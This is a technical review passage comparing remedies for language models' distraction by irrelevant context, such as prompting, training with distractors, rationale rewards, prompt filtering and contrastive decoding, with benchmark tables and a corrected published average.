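The two studies used different prompts, so they don't show that Shi and colleagues' instruction has stopped working. But most distractors in NoisyBench are far longer than the one irrelevant sentence in a GSM-IC problem, and telling a model that it may ignore irrelevant text helps little if the model can't tell which text is irrelevant.

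*Reasoning Shift* (2026) gives another reason why prompting may fail. It reports that irrelevant context can make models reason for less time. Asking for more careful and thorough reasoning did not reverse this, since reasoning models responded little to such requests. Models also rated their confidence in the same piece of reasoning higher when the irrelevant context was present, and an overconfident model may not check its work even when prompted to.

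Solved examples in the prompt can also make a model perform worse. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 13B solved questions with or without search results, then had it answer new questions with the top search result in the prompt. The model scored more than 2 points lower on average when the examples included the top search result than when they included no search results. Yoran and colleagues suggest that such examples encourage the model to rely too heavily on whatever it retrieves. Shi and colleagues' example with the peaches, by contrast, taught the model to ignore irrelevant details.

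### Training on good and bad passages

Models that have rarely seen search results in training have had little chance to learn that some are useless. Yoran and colleagues therefore trained Llama 2 13B to answer questions correctly when given passages of mixed quality. Each question came with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. They used only 1,000 examples for questions that need a single fact.

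They compared this model with one trained on questions without passages and one trained on questions with only the top result. Mixed training gained 2.4 to 2.7 points on average over training without passages, depending on the quality of the test passages. Its gain over training on top results was 0.2 points when the test used top results, 0.4 with low-ranked ones and 3.2 with random ones. Bad passages in the training data therefore helped mainly when the test passages were also bad, and they did not reduce the benefit of good ones.

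After a few hours of training, the model did about as well with random passages as a model trained and tested without any passages, as a robust model should. This is good evidence that distraction by random passages is largely learned, at least on the types of questions the model was trained on.

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether passages that are more distracting make better training material. They built three training sets from 800 questions in Natural Questions, each paired with five passages. The first set used ordinary search results, and the second used reranked ones. In the third, "hard" set, half of the prompts combined one relevant passage with the four most distracting passages available, and the other half contained five highly distracting passages and no relevant ones.

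The hard set produced gains of up to about 7.5 points over the other two sets. The largest gain was on WebQA, which consists of questions people typed into a search engine. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy there was 49.7% with the hard set, compared with 42.1% with ordinary search results. The next table separates test prompts by whether any passage contained the answer.

| Model and test questions | No answer in passages: search-result training | No answer in passages: hard training | Answer in passages: search-result training | Answer in passages: hard training |
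|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Natural Questions | 13.3% | 21.4% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WebQA | 20.7% | 35.0% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21.0% | 32.0% | 62.4% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WebQA | 28.4% | 36.8% | 59.9% | 59.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came on prompts in which no passage contained the answer, so the model could answer correctly only from its parametric knowledge or by a lucky guess. Amiraz and colleagues attribute the gain to robustness against distracting passages, but the hard set also gave the model a lot of practice at answering when the passages were useless. Ordinary search results would have given it that practice only when the search failed. Separating the two effects would require training sets with the same share of prompts whose passages lack the answer, but with different degrees of distraction.

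After this training, an assistant that is supposed to answer only from its documents may answer from memory when they don't contain the answer.

### Training on arithmetic with distractors

The GSM-DC benchmark provides the clearest test of whether a model can learn to ignore distractors, because its program controls exactly what is relevant. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 generated problems of up to 15 steps, with different numbers of distractors. For a two-step problem, "light" meant at most two distractors, "medium" three or four, and "hard" five or more. The table shows the strict step-accuracy score.

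| Training problems | Test with distractors, up to 15 steps | Test without distractors, up to 15 steps | Test with distractors, 16 to 22 steps | Test without distractors, 16 to 22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9% | 82.0% | 13.2% | 17.1% |
| Light | 64.8% | 67.3% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 69.4% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| Hard | 78.0% | 82.3% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| Mixture of levels | 73.2% | 78.1% | 15.3% | 15.6% |

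Adding distractors lowered accuracy on problems of familiar length by 46 points for the model trained without them, but by only about 4 points after hard training. Hard training did not reduce accuracy on clean problems. Even a very small transformer can therefore learn to solve problems almost as accurately with distractors as without them, so the way attention works does not make this weakness unavoidable.

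This applies only to distractors like those seen in training. The training and test problems came from the same templates, so the model may have learned to trace the needed quantities through this kind of puzzle. It was not trained on other distractors, such as a sentence about a neighbour's shampoo or a misleading web page.

Training with light or medium distraction lowered accuracy on clean problems by more than 12 points. This is puzzling, because problems with few distractors should resemble clean problems more than those with many do. Yang and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than variety, since hard training also beat the mixture. That may be right, but it does not explain why training with a few distractors led to lower accuracy on clean problems than training with none.

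Yang and colleagues also used a second model, a process reward model, to score partial solutions. They trained it on solutions they had deliberately spoiled with irrelevant quantities or wrong arithmetic. The solver then proposed several next steps at a time and continued only from the highest-scoring ones. On problems longer than those in training, this raised the hard-trained model's accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2%. Distractors can't have caused most of its failures on these problems, since removing them altogether raised its accuracy only to 19.9%. The search probably helped with long calculations in general.

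### Rewarding the search for useful information

Training a model on the right answer does not teach it how to find that answer. Lee and colleagues addressed this with a training set called NoisyInstruct and an extra reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE).

Each NoisyInstruct example starts with a question and its answer from an existing collection that covers mathematics, coding, science, conversation and other areas. A model writes a hint that helps with the question but does not give the answer. The researchers also add distractors from other sources, of the same three kinds as in NoisyBench. The prompt can contain the question alone, the question with the hint, the question with a distractor, or all three.

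They trained models on this material in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given response, which here contains the answer and the helpful reference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The basic reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and in the right format.

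RARE adds a step in which the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information between two markers while reasoning. A judge model compares this text with the stored reference and gives a reward of one if they match and zero otherwise.

Suppose a question asks what three tickets cost, the hint gives the price of one ticket as $4, and a distractor gives the price of parking. Two responses both answer $12, but one quotes the ticket price, while the other quotes the parking price and reaches $12 through a lucky mistake. The basic reward is the same for both. RARE gives the first a higher reward, so the model is rewarded for using the right information as well as for reaching the right answer.

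For Qwen3-4B with random documents, Lee and colleagues report an average of 35.7 before training, 21.2 after supervised fine-tuning, 38.1 with the basic reward and 55.5 with RARE as well. The last figure must be an error. The paper uses the harmonic mean, and the eleven scores in that row give

11 / (1/37.6 + 1/72.4 + 1/63.2 + 1/33.4 + 1/28.8 + 1/32.5 + 1/73.3 + 1/50.4 + 1/89.2 + 1/39.5 + 1/40.5) ≈ 44.6

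The ordinary average of the scores is 51.0, and a harmonic mean can't exceed the ordinary average. The other three published averages match their scores. With the corrected average, the gain over the untrained model is 25%, less than half the published 55.4%. The following table uses the corrected average and gives the others as published.

| Model | Distractor | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Basic reward | Basic reward and RARE |
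|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chat | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negative | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chat | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negative | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
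| Qwen3-30B | Random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Random chat | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Hard negative | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE raised the average in all nine rows, which is better evidence than any single figure. But the largest gain depends heavily on one test, a set of logic puzzles called BBEH-Mini. When the distractors were random documents, Qwen3-4B scored 15.9 on this test with the basic reward and 33.4 with RARE. With the other two kinds of distractor, it scored about 22 with RARE. Without BBEH-Mini, the averages in the first row would differ by less than 2 points (44.4 and 46.2).

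The untrained scores are also uncertain, because the paper's two sets of results differ without explanation. The other set gives untrained Qwen3-4B an average of 45.2 with random documents, slightly higher than the corrected score after training. The Llama model's untrained scores are the same in both sets, so its results are the safest to rely on. Its ordinary average with random documents rose from 36.2 to 42.6 under the basic reward and to 45.2 under RARE. Qwen3-30B, the largest of the three models, gained at most 2.8 points from the complete method.

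During training, the share of responses in which a distractor misled the reasoning fell faster with RARE than with the basic reward alone. This supports the view that models often go wrong when choosing which information to use, as the small model in GSM-DC did. But there could be a simpler explanation, because RARE gives the model feedback on an intermediate step, and such feedback might improve reasoning even if the step didn't involve finding information.

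Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine rows, although a similar method had worked for Yoran and colleagues. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing abilities. Their models had already learned to reason at length, so they had more abilities to lose than Llama 2. Lee and colleagues also capped training examples at 8,192 tokens, well below the length of most distractors in the benchmark.

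*DAGGER* (2026) trains a model to turn a mathematical problem with distractors into a graph of calculations, which a program then carries out. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 checked examples first teaches the model the format, and reinforcement learning then lets it try different solutions. A graph that runs but gives the wrong answer earns at most half of the full reward.

### Removing irrelevant text first

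Another approach is to remove the distractor before the model answers. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, did this by calling the model twice. The model first rewrites the prompt to leave out anything irrelevant, then answers using only the rewritten version.

In one GSM-IC problem, the task is to find how many pieces of candy Mary has, and the distractor is a sentence about Max having 1,000 more books than she does. Llama 2 70B used the 1,000 and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem first, it dropped the sentence about Max and gave the correct answer, 25. Rewriting the problem first raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on variants with an on-topic distractor.

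Rewriting the prompt worked better on trivia questions to which the user had added a tentative opinion, such as a guess at the answer. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the model's 82.0% with no opinion in the prompt. But when the user suggested the correct answer, the model did better with the guess than without it, and rewriting removed that advantage.

Weston and Sukhbaatar attribute distraction to the attention mechanism, which tends to give some weight to irrelevant text and too much to repeated words. Their results don't test this explanation, because removing a distractor should help regardless of why it was harmful. The results do show that a model can often identify a distractor when that is its only task, even if the same sentence misleads it while it is solving the problem. Recognizing irrelevant text and ignoring it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

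*Contextual Drag* (2026) found a similar separation when the misleading context was an earlier, flawed attempt at a problem. Errors in the attempt could influence a model's new solution even when the model had checked the attempt and recognized them. Having the model clean up the attempt first, or training it to discard a faulty attempt and start again, only partly reduced the harm.

The main risk of filtering is removing something the model needs. Weston and Sukhbaatar describe a variant that keeps the original text alongside the rewritten version, which preserves the evidence but leaves the distractor in the prompt.

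Yoran and colleagues measured this trade-off with a much smaller filter. Their system answers each question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without. A model with 407 million parameters checks whether the passage supports the first answer. If it doesn't, the system gives the answer produced without the passage. With this filter, retrieval didn't lower accuracy on any of the five question sets, but it helped less when the passages were good.

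To find out why, the researchers examined cases in which the filter rejected a passage that had led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the passage did support the answer and the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the passage didn't fully establish the answer, and the model had probably combined it with its parametric knowledge. A strict filter discards evidence like this that is relevant but insufficient.

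A filter that is a language model can also be distracted. Lee and colleagues tested three systems in which Gemini 3 repeatedly revised the prompt or kept notes for the model that answered. None helped much on NoisyBench. They removed only part of the irrelevant material and sometimes discarded information the task required.

### Resisting context and using it

Most remedies target one fault, and researchers usually test them only on that fault. A model that ignored its context completely would pass any test of resistance to distractors. *CUB*, by Hagström and colleagues, therefore tests seven techniques on correct passages, irrelevant passages and passages that contradict what the model would otherwise answer. For Natural Questions, the irrelevant passages are hard negatives from the same Wikipedia page as the correct one.

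A model scores a point if it gives the answer in a correct or contradicting passage. If the passage is irrelevant, the model scores a point for giving the same answer as it did without a passage. The techniques include fine-tuning, better prompts and switching off attention heads, which is similar to the head masking that Liu and Chu tried. In a "multi-agent" method, copies of the model separately judge whether the passage is relevant and whether the answer follows the passage.

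Two other techniques use contrastive decoding, which calculates the probabilities of the next token with and without the passage and combines them. One version, adaptive contrastive decoding, weights the passage according to how uncertain the model is with and without it.

The table shows the combinations that no other combination beat on both measures on Natural Questions. "Uses relevant passages" is the average for correct and contradicting passages.

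| Model and technique | Uses relevant passages | Resists irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuning | 74.2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, adaptive contrastive decoding | 67.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, adaptive contrastive decoding | 65.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, multi-agent | 59.1% | 73.3% |

Techniques that made models more resistant to irrelevant passages consistently made them use relevant passages less. Averaged over models and kinds of passage, the seven techniques barely improved performance on Natural Questions or on DRUID, the set of real claims and evidence. Many of them seem to change how much a model relies on context in general, without making it much better at identifying which context it should rely on.

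The scoring makes the trade-off look somewhat clearer than it is. The contradicting passages for Natural Questions contain a substituted answer, so a model gets credit for following a false statement. A model also loses a point if an irrelevant passage changes its answer from wrong to right. On DRUID, the multi-agent method with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct scored well on both measures, at 74.3% and 94.1%. But the test contains only about 17 irrelevant passages, so the 94.1% probably represents 16 of them.

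*CUB* also shows that an easy test can make a remedy look more effective than it is. On CounterFact, a set of one-line statements, prompting, fine-tuning and one form of head suppression all gave models nearly perfect scores with contradicting passages. These techniques did not improve scores comparably on the more realistic sets. Yoran and colleagues' training avoided the trade-off, but they tested it on the kinds of question the model had trained on.

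### Remedies for newer models

No published test seems to compare these remedies on the leading models of late 2026. The strongest model in *CUB* is GPT-4.1, and the largest one it fine-tunes has 32 billion parameters. Newer models may need some remedies less. For example, the 2025 reasoning models that already solve the hardest variants of GSM-IC would gain little on it from a vote over 20 answers.

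The most relevant recent result concerns the design of the system around the model. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna agents choose which saved pages to open, and hundreds of distractor pages barely affected the agents. This filters pages without discarding any, because an agent can return to a page it skipped.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a more direct way to tell a model what to use. Each instruction and piece of data in the prompt gets its own labelled block, and a final block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. For training, the researchers add one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to each example and keep the correct output the same. A model that relies on position or commanding language instead of the labels makes mistakes, which training then corrects.

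This suits a program that can already identify the file or message a task concerns. A search system usually can't supply such a label, because if it could identify the passage that held the answer, it could return that passage alone.
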